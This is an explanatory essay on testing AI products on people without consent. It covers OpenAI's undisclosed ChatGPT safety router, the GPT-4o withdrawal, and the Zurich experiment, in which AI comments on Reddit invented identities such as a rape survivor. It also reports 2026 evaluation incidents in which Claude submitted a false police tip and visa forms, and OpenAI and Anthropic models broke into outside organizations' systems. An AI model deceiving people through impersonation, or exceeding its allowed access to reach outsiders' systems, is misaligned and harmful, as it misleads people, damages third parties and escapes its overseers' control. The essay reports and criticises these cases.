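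OpenAI's main reason was that people turn to ChatGPT in their worst moments. Its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. OpenAI did not mention the Raine case in this notice, but heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* linked the safeguard to the allegation that ChatGPT had offered to help a teenager write a suicide note. After the Raines sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and switching to a stricter model mid-conversation is a plausible remedy.

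OpenAI did not tell users about the test when it began. On September 27, some users worked out that a system was redirecting their messages, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed it. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Turley said that the router considered each message separately and that any switch was temporary, so a user could get one answer from another model and the next from GPT-4o. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but The Decoder reported that it did not notify users of a switch.

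Turley's description of the trigger, "sensitive and emotional topics", was also wider than most readers of the September notice would have expected, because it covers far more than acute distress. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user writing as Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT and found that the router had sent harmless, affectionate messages to a different model. The model Lex had chosen answered a request to condense the chatbot's last reply, but when Lex added a compliment and a pet name to the same request, the router sent it to a model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety".

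Lex's sample is small, comes from one person's unusual conversations, and doesn't measure how often the router made such switches overall. Lex also overstates the contradiction with the September notice, in which OpenAI gave acute distress only as an example. Still, the exchanges show that the router could react to warmth alone, and Turley's description is consistent with that.

Paying customers were especially angry. They had subscribed partly to choose their model, and they could not turn the router off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "UI theater". Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children. Lex argued that supplying a model other than the one a customer had selected might break Australian consumer law. But according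 to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, and OpenAI had given itself 120 days to improve them.

### Wrong switches and missed crises

Any router of this kind will switch some messages from people who are fine and miss some from people in danger. A more sensitive router misses fewer crises but wrongly switches more people. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it has to "tolerate some false positives" to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

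The rarity of crises makes the tradeoff worse. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose, for illustration, that a router catches 90 percent of these and wrongly switches 1 percent of all other messages, which most engineers would consider accurate. Of a million messages, 500 would contain such signs. The router would catch 450 of them and miss 50, and it would also switch 9,995 messages that contained none. That is about 22 wrong switches for every correct one.

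Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A wrong switch usually gives the user a colder or more cautious answer, and perhaps the feeling that someone has mistaken affection for illness, while a missed crisis can end in death. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then had. On these figures, preventing a few deaths would justify a great many irritating switches.

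That conclusion assumes that the second model does better. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The reduction was 39 percent in conversations that suggested psychosis, mania or similar problems. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so these figures are rough, but they support the switch.

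Outside testing gave more mixed results. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted conversations five times each on GPT-4o and two newer models, and had an AI system score the answers against clinical criteria. The average score for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 out of 10 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, a small model from the newer generation. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for safe advice, against 9.68 for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not name GPT-5-mini among the models that receive switched messages, so these results do not measure the router. They do suggest that switching a distressed person to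 a newer model can make some answers worse.

The router also burdens some users more than others. It doesn't affect people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets, but it can repeatedly interrupt someone who confides in ChatGPT every day. If these users learn that emotional language triggers a switch to a stricter model, they may start hiding their feelings, and the router would then miss more of the crises it is meant to detect.

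OpenAI had a reasonable case for not offering everyone an off switch, since people experiencing a delusion may be the most eager to use it, but it had a much weaker case for switching people to another model without notice. A short on-screen message would have told them which model was answering, and the safeguard would still have worked. OpenAI might worry that a notice would make a suicidal person feel judged, but neutral wording could reduce that risk. The Belmont commission distinguished disclosure that would ruin a study from disclosure that is merely inconvenient, and nothing OpenAI said at the time suggests that notice would have ruined the test.

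### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. The promise most relevant to live testing was an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users would try some new versions before launch and give the company direct feedback.

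An alpha phase would answer much of the objection to testing on people without their consent. It could also have caught the April problem, because users who described their experience in their own words noticed the flattery at once, while ratings had hidden it. But volunteers for early software are likely to be confident and technically minded, and few may resemble a lonely teenager or someone at risk of psychosis. OpenAI committed to using the phase only "in some cases". It ran the routing test five months later without asking users to opt in or letting them opt out.

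OpenAI soon adjusted the router to send sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT, according to a company document from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Later that month, the company reported that answers that fell short of its standards had become 65 to 80 percent less common across several mental-health topics. These results mainly concern the updated GPT-5. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credited the 65 percent improvement to the new model and "additional safeguards", so it is unknown how much the router contributed. The report also omits how often the router switched messages wrongly or missed a crisis, and both figures are needed to judge the test.

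OpenAI's 2026 update for detecting danger that builds slowly disrupted users less than the router had. In internal testing of everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference among users between answers with and without the update. A safeguard that most people do not notice avoids much of the router's disruption, though OpenAI's approval ratings had already proved a weak guide to harm.

The company was under commercial pressure throughout. In October 2025 Turley told employees that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That goal gives a company a reason to favor tests that measure approval and safeguards that annoy few people.

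### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Some users had grown attached to the model that the lawsuits blame. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice, then brought it back for paying users within days in response to protests under the hashtag #keep4o. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that newer models now offered more control over warmth and tone. Since hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT daily, 0.1 percent could still mean several hundred thousand users.

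GPT-4o responded less well to crises, so replacing it probably protected some people, but it distressed others. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the August protest. In about 27 percent, users expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and in 13 percent they said that people's work or routines depended on it. Some wrote of grief, and one regretted not getting to say goodbye. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate in public, so this sample cannot show how common such grief was.

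Other companies' users have reacted even more strongly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes research that compared the arrival of GPT-5 with the earlier removal of erotic roleplay from Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Posts by Replika users showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.

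In the broadest study, *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which a company altered or shut down an AI companion. They compared Reddit posts before and after each change, using other communities to account for wider trends. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. The effects were generally larger when a change cut people off more from their companion, and several were larger when the company gave them less help with the change.

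This average probably overstates the effect of a typical change because, except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only changes that had already provoked a documented backlash. They also did not diagnose anyone. They measured the language of online communities, which can shift because different people are posting. But companies can act on their finding about transition support, which agrees with an experiment they cite by Kim and colleagues, in which people warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than people who were not.

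Two weeks' notice was therefore better than none, though it did not prevent anger. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the February retirement. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five Reddit communities, recommends going beyond notice by designing an explicit ending that gives people closure and steers them toward human relationships. That advice suits lonely users better than those who had built GPT-4o into their work, who mainly need time and a replacement that does the same job.

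Wu also used an AI model to classify what the protesters wanted. Protesters asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them in 46 percent of the 27,560 posts that made a clear demand, and to restore or keep GPT-4o in 42 percent. About 21 percent included objections to routing and other interference with the model's behavior. Only 311 posts, or 1 percent, included a request for compensation or another specific remedy. Wu has not finished checking these classifications. The posts also came from 6,270 accounts whose owners had chosen to join a protest, and the people who were harmed most may not have been among them.

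## The hidden AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on a Reddit discussion forum and let its members believe that people had written them. They wanted to know how well AI can change minds outside the laboratory. Unlike OpenAI, which had tested its own product on its own customers, the Zurich researchers had no connection with the forum, and its rules banned undisclosed AI. Members learned of the experiment only when their moderators announced it on April 26, 2025.

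### How the experiment worked

The forum, r/changemyview, has almost 4 million members. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster publicly awards its author a "delta". The researchers used these deltas to measure persuasion.

The researchers explained their aims in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract they circulated anonymously. Experts had warned that propagandists could use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to manipulate public opinion. Many earlier experiments on this danger relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed and who may not react as they would in an ordinary online argument.

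The researchers' software selected new posts that a model could answer without information about recent events, and randomly assigned each one to one of three kinds of reply. A generic reply drew only on the post. For a personalized reply, a second model used the poster's last 100 posts and comments to predict the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The model writing the reply took these predictions into account. A "community aligned" reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the software generated 16 drafts, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed each comment to screen out harmful content.

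Many of the AI's comments included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one in which the AI wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, describing what had happened to him at 15. In other comments it wrote as a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the researchers' instructions to the AI for profiling members, which falsely stated that these users had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

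### What the persuasion rates show

The researchers reported that all three kinds of AI comment earned deltas far more often than human replies did.

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human replies | 2.7% | 2–3% |

These figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the AI commented on, because the researchers left out every post that had since been deleted. This would inflate the results if people who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts. But deletions alone probably don't explain the gap. If the missing posts were spread evenly across the three groups and none of them produced a delta, the rates would fall to about 8, 8 and 4 percent, still above the human figure. The Decoder's *Researchers used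 AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives overall totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a similar rate of just under 8 percent.

The comparison with humans is a more serious weakness. The researchers randomly chose which kind of AI reply a post would get, but they did not randomly choose between an AI and a person. The human figure is an average over all the direct replies people chose to write, including careless ones, while each AI comment was picked as the best of 16 drafts. For a tougher comparison, the researchers ranked the AI against individual members who commented often. The personalized comments did better than 99 percent of these members and 98 percent of those who had earned at least 30 deltas.

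Most of those members were presumably writing about their own lives, however, while the AI could invent one, since none of the three versions seems to have required it to tell the truth. Nobody can therefore tell how much of its success came from good arguments and how much from made-up experience. The results also offer little evidence that profiling people makes AI more persuasive, since personalized comments did better than generic ones by only 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

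A delta is a weak measure of belief. The researchers did not check whether anyone's change of mind lasted, or whether every poster was human. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, point out that Reddit now hosts so much AI-generated content that the experiment's AI may sometimes have been persuading other AI.

The researchers also wrote that no member voiced a suspicion of AI during the experiment, and warned that bots could blend into online communities unnoticed. But Reddit may have been catching bots that members missed. It removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Alpert and Adams, and a company spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that Reddit had identified most of them before the researchers came forward.

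Even with these flaws, the experiment showed that AI comments full of invented detail could persuade a fair number of people who did not know they were in a test. A real propagandist would work in much the same way.

### The case for secrecy

In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators what they had done. In a message that the CMV Mod Team (2025) reproduced in its announcement, *META*, they argued that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". Members who know that some replies come from AI will read every reply with suspicion, while a propagandist's targets get no warning. The researchers apologized for breaking the rule against AI comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify it.

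The researchers also had reasons to think the risk was low. People come to r/changemyview to hear arguments against their own views, and a member of the team had checked every comment. The university's ethics committee later agreed that the risks were minimal and the insights important. A defender could add that propagandists can run the same operation without telling anyone, and that it is better for platforms to learn about the danger from academics.

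The human review is less reassuring than it sounds, because the reviewers approved comments in which the AI posed as a rape survivor and as a trauma counselor. In a Reddit comment quoted in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the researchers said none of their comments advocated harmful positions. Yet The Decoder reported one that called for killing people born with severe disabilities. A reviewer looking for abusive or dangerous text can also easily approve a comment that is harmful mainly because the reader believes it.

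The argument for secrecy applies to the people whose reactions the researchers were measuring, not to the moderators, who could have known about the experiment without changing how anyone else read the comments. One moderator said in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that the team is happy to help researchers, especially those who ask first. The moderators say they would have refused this experiment. That would have kept it off the forum but would not have spoiled any data. In the Belmont commission's terms, avoiding a likely refusal looks more like convenience than necessity.

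### What the critics objected to

The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation of people who had never agreed to it. They objected to the profiling and the invented identities, and rejected the claim that a gap in the research literature could justify either. They also thought the study had revealed nothing new. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, objected less to the deception itself than to deliberately breaking the rules a community had built its trust on. He also considered the science poor.

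Several scholars told The Atlantic that the Zurich experiment was worse than Facebook's News Feed experiment. Facebook changed which real posts users saw from their friends, whereas the Zurich researchers showed users false testimony, sometimes after studying their posting history.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) when an ethics committee can let researchers skip consent. Her conditions resemble the Common Rule's, starting with minimal risk, but she adds that the knowledge must be worth the intrusion and that people must be able to withdraw their data afterwards. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils.

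The experiment fails the first of these standards. Hurst thought that the AI's posing as a trauma therapist probably made the experiment more than low-risk, since people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She admitted that, as a reviewer, she might not have foreseen the AI doing this. A committee cannot know in advance what an AI will write, but it can forbid invented identities and require the researchers to stop if any appear.

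### Review, warning and withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and cited an approval number. The university said its ethics committee had only given advice. In April 2024 the committee assessed a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization, including one that used chatbots in online forums. According to the university's statement to 404 Media, the committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead in secret and broke the forum's rules. The committee had no power to stop them because its assessments are only recommendations.

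The CMV Mod Team adds that the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. The university also disputes that it was responsible. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher started the experiment after leaving the university in September 2024. As with Cornell and Facebook, the institution that reviewed the work said someone else had carried it out. The university still investigated the moderators' complaint, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

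At first the researchers refused to apologize to the forum's members or to give up publication. The ethics committee supported publication, saying that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Within days of the moderators' announcement, the researchers had apologized, dropped their plans to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Reddit did not say publicly what it was demanding, and neither side appears to have announced an outcome.

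The researchers paid a price too. One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic.

The moderators wanted the results withheld as a deterrent, because researchers who can publish such work have a reason to repeat it. But because the results were withheld, other scientists cannot properly check the findings, and the members went through the experiment for even less public benefit.

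### What the forum's members received

Members got an explanation from the moderators and an apology from the researchers. The moderators also published contact details and a list of 13 accounts that were still active, so people could look up the comments and see whether they had argued with a bot. This first list left out accounts Reddit had already removed, so people who had replied to those accounts had a harder time finding out. The decision to stop using the data had the same practical effect as letting everyone withdraw from the study, but it came only after the researchers had collected and analyzed the data.

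None of the reported remedies included money. The moderators had asked the university for any further relief it considered appropriate, but the reply they described offered none. Most members would have struggled to show a loss that money could repair. Someone who had confided in an account posing as a fellow survivor had a stronger claim, but nobody appears to have contacted the people in the most sensitive conversations individually or offered them support.

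The volunteer moderators did much of the work that followed. They negotiated with the researchers for more than a month, filed the complaint, informed the members and handled the reaction. An ethics committee that considers only the risks to research subjects would overlook this work.

### Harm to a community

In their announcement, the moderators argued that such experiments "impact communities, not just individuals". Even if the AI comments did no lasting harm to any one reader, members might become less willing to describe a painful experience, or to change their minds in response to someone else's, because they can no longer assume the other person is real. That would damage the forum itself and affect people who never saw one of the comments. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell researcher quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members did not trust that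 they were talking to people.

Individual consent cannot fully prevent this kind of harm, because if one member agrees to argue with a hidden bot, the bot still deceives everyone else who reads the thread. The experiment measured only the effect on the person who started each discussion, but the AI accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, so other members were clearly reading and approving their comments.

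*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments like this with medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The doctors must keep the infection from spreading to outsiders, tell volunteers about that danger, and show that no other method would work. The comparison is useful because it draws attention to people outside the sample, though a clinic can isolate a volunteer far more easily than a researcher can contain a public comment.

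*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the AI's comments from an archive that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a personal history, in 42.9 percent of them. It criticized or corrected the other person's view in 93.3 percent and cited outside sources, such as laws or research, in 74.8 percent. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human replies made no claim to authority, but the comparison is loose because those studies covered different discussions.

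Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to label the comments. They checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors, but some of their categories are broad. For example, they report that the experiment's AI "targeted" identities in 46.1 percent of comments, but that figure includes comments that merely mention teenagers or American tourists. The figure for claimed identities is more informative because an AI has no profession or past, so every such claim was false. They conclude that rules built around individual consent may miss harm to a community, and they suggest banning impersonation in forums meant for debate.

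Nobody has measured how much trust the forum lost. That trust was arguably already misplaced, since other bots were probably active on Reddit, and the scandal arguably made members more realistic. Much of the distress came from learning about the experiment rather than from first reading the comments, but counting that in the researchers' favor would have given them a reason never to tell anyone.

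Survey evidence suggests that people object more to secrecy than to bots. Straub, Burton and colleagues surveyed 499 American social media users for *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (2024), before the Reddit experiment became public. About 38 percent said that whether participants knew about a study was extremely important to how concerned they would be, the highest share for any factor. The share was 21 percent for the type of data and 16 percent for the number of users studied. Respondents cared less about whether a researcher or an automated account delivered the treatment. On average, they found four real experiments somewhat acceptable, including ones in which researchers had sent people private messages or publicly replied to their posts.

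In a later letter, *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub wrote that many users find the use of bots ethically troubling, a stronger claim than the survey paper reports. He wants users to help shape such research through citizen juries and advisory boards. The survey used a paid online panel and did not ask about bots that pose as rape survivors, so it may understate how strongly people would react to the Zurich experiment.

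### Measuring persuasion without hidden bots

OpenAI had already tested its models on material from r/changemyview without posting anything there. According to its *o3 mini system card*, the company collected old posts and replies that had proved persuasive, and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators read each post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI estimated that a reply from o3-mini or either of two other models had roughly an 80 to 90 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human reply.

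No forum member saw an AI comment during OpenAI's test, although the test used members' writing. The human replies were also more persuasive than the average in the Zurich experiment, because OpenAI had chosen persuasive ones.

The evaluators in OpenAI's test were judging arguments about other people's opinions, so OpenAI could not tell whether the original poster would have changed their mind, or how an AI would do once the poster replied. It also could not learn whether an invented biography would have made a reply more convincing, or whether members or Reddit's software would have spotted a bot. The moderators fairly cited the test as a more ethical way to study the same subject, but it answers a narrower question.

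Experiments with willing participants can randomly assign people to an AI or a human persuader and compare the two directly, which the Zurich team could not do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a political position, discuss it by text with their assigned partner, and then rate it again. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

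Researchers can even study harmful persuasion this way. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which volunteers knew they were talking to an AI and that some of what they read might be false. Everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory went through a corrective debriefing before leaving.

Both papers came out after the Reddit experiment, so the Zurich researchers could not have relied on them. But laboratory studies had already suggested that AI could be more persuasive than most people, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic. The hidden experiment could add evidence about people who did not know they were being studied. Volunteers may pay closer attention than someone scrolling through a forum, or be more willing to go along with an argument, and a consent form cannot entirely remove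 that difference.

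## AI evaluations that touched outsiders' systems in 2026

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing its AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 when the model sent a message to the Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. The message suggested that the sender might know something about one of the cases listed there. The police did not know that an AI model had sent it until Anthropic told them on October 7.

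The Zurich researchers had at least chosen to study r/changemyview, but nobody was studying the Philadelphia police. In 2026, AI models reached the systems of several companies and government agencies that nobody was studying either. This happened during evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

### The false homicide tip

Anthropic had asked Claude to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report. The instruction did not rule out submitting forms. Many public webpages exist to collect form submissions, so a model that works through random pages will eventually reach one where a false entry matters. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, Claude filled in and submitted the tip form.

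The tip does not seem to have affected any investigation. After hearing from Anthropic, the police found it in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them. The site's own screening had marked it as spam and stopped it. Without that screening, a detective might have spent hours on the tip, or a family might have heard about a false lead.

The Philadelphia police department responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The police had not been told about the tip for 81 days, and The Business Times reported that they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Rosenberg (2026) reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials later met Anthropic's representatives.

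*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on October 9, describes several groups of cases, some of them on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. In one group, Claude submitted sensitive forms that it should not have. In another, it accessed data that required a fee or an access token, so the owner may have lost a payment as well as control of the data. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reported that the State Department received 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

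Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It had notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, no one else can check how small the impact was. Philadelphia is an exception because its police publicly described what they had found in their own records.

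The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that companies immediately disclose unauthorized behavior by their agents and called disclosure "not optional", according to Cross.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when the models reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's own security team detected the activity and stopped it. The company publicly disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. Its notice, quoted in Willison (2026), described the AI model used in the attack as "still not known".

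OpenAI gave the dates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its models first got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the next day its staff connected the alarm to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, in a notice that said its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That is accurate, but the discovery came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

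Hugging Face had begun containing the damage and reconstructing what had happened before the two companies' teams spoke. It did not know whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign government or a test that had gone wrong, and a company in that position has to prepare for the worst. OpenAI could have spared it much of that uncertainty by noticing sooner.

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw models getting forbidden internet access. The company wrote that the later breach of Hugging Face "should never have occurred" and concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI also has a system that monitors its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

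Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated together, and Hugging Face published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), security researchers, executives and others pressed OpenAI hard at the end of July to give its own full account. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26.

OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which lets security teams use its models' hacking skills for defense. This probably helped, but it is little compensation, because OpenAI was inviting other defenders to apply to the same program. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly said he saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI and thanked the company for its collaboration, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

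OpenAI also found that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. On July 28 it said it would continue to notify the services' owners. The account holders would find out only if OpenAI also wrote to them or the services told them.

### Organizations that noticed nothing

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the review on July 23 and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incident dated from April.

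On July 27 Anthropic notified the organizations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it had been using. Anthropic reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third organization when it published its account on July 30.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, adds a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It took place in January, but the company identified it only in August. By then Anthropic had notified everyone affected, widened its search to about 481 million records, and found nothing else as serious.

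In the worst of the first three incidents, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. If those rows describe customers, the customers are also affected and depend on the company to tell them. Another incident reached 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude obtained some of its credentials. Anthropic's figure of three organizations includes only those whose infrastructure Claude broke into, so it understates how many outsiders the tests touched.

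Late disclosure matters more after an intrusion than after a hidden experiment on a news feed. A Facebook user who learned of the 2012 experiment two years late could be angry but had nothing to repair. A company that does not know it was broken into may keep using passwords that were stolen and leave the same weakness open to criminals.

Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review, sending the first notifications four days later, but its conduct in the months before is harder to defend. The company acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the test environment more carefully, watched the tests as they ran and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. It did none of this well enough until OpenAI's announcement, which came after Hugging Face had reported the attack. The organizations that Anthropic notified in July therefore found out partly because of the security team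 at Hugging Face, another victim.

| Who was affected | First contact | Who noticed first | When the tester told them | Reported help or redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face | By July 21 | Joint investigation and access to OpenAI's program for defenders |
| Three organizations | April at the earliest | Anthropic, by July 24 | July 27 for the two it could reach | Help with repairs |
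| A fourth organization | January | Anthropic, in August | By September 9 | None beyond the notice |
| Philadelphia police | July 18 | Anthropic | October 7 | A meeting |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a payment to anyone affected. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", even though a misunderstanding with Irregular had contributed to the incidents. The fixes it listed were changes to its own testing, and it did not mention covering anyone's costs.

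The incidents also disrupted the companies' own work. OpenAI paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work, at what it called "significant cost". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had done the same with some of its training. These losses give both companies a reason to be more careful, but they don't compensate an organization that had to clean up its own systems.

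### How outsiders differ from users

The people in the Facebook and ChatGPT tests had chosen to use the service and had accepted some terms, however weak that was as consent. They could leave, and they might benefit if the test improved the product. The Philadelphia police and the organizations in Anthropic's incidents had none of this. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a hacking test, though it collaborated with OpenAI on other matters.

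Meyer's defense of experiments without consent does not cover these cases, because it requires that those who bear the risk also stand to benefit. A police department gains little from an evaluation of Claude's browsing beyond what everyone gains from safer AI.

The companies could not practically have asked for consent either, because they did not know in advance whose systems their models would reach. The outsiders were bystanders, like pedestrians near a driverless test car, and ethics review offers bystanders little protection.

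The exposure was also unintended, which makes the July incidents more like industrial accidents than experiments. The useful questions are whether the company running the test contained and monitored it, how soon it warned the people affected, and who repaired the damage. It makes no sense to ask whether Hugging Face got the better or worse version of a product.

Lack of intent is a better excuse in some of these cases than in others. OpenAI and Anthropic meant their hacking tests to have no contact with the outside world, but in the Philadelphia test, Anthropic deliberately sent a model to carry out tasks on strangers' websites. The company did not intend a false murder tip, but some contact with outsiders was certain, and it could have foreseen that some of the pages would have forms.

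### The case for these evaluations

Anthropic calls cybersecurity evaluations a critical step in developing and releasing models, because understanding a model's abilities in detail lets the company design suitable safeguards. OpenAI gives the same reason. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and that evaluations help determine whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards go with it.

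Both companies ran the hacking tests without the safeguards that protect the public from released models, again because they needed to measure a model's full ability. If a company tests only the restricted version, it may underestimate what someone could do after getting around the restrictions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior it found.

Skipping the tests would also put outsiders at risk. A company that released a model without knowing the model's hacking ability might give criminals a tool for attacking the same organizations on a much larger scale. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. Defenders benefit from learning about such abilities early, and the reports from Hugging Face and OpenAI gave them a detailed warning.

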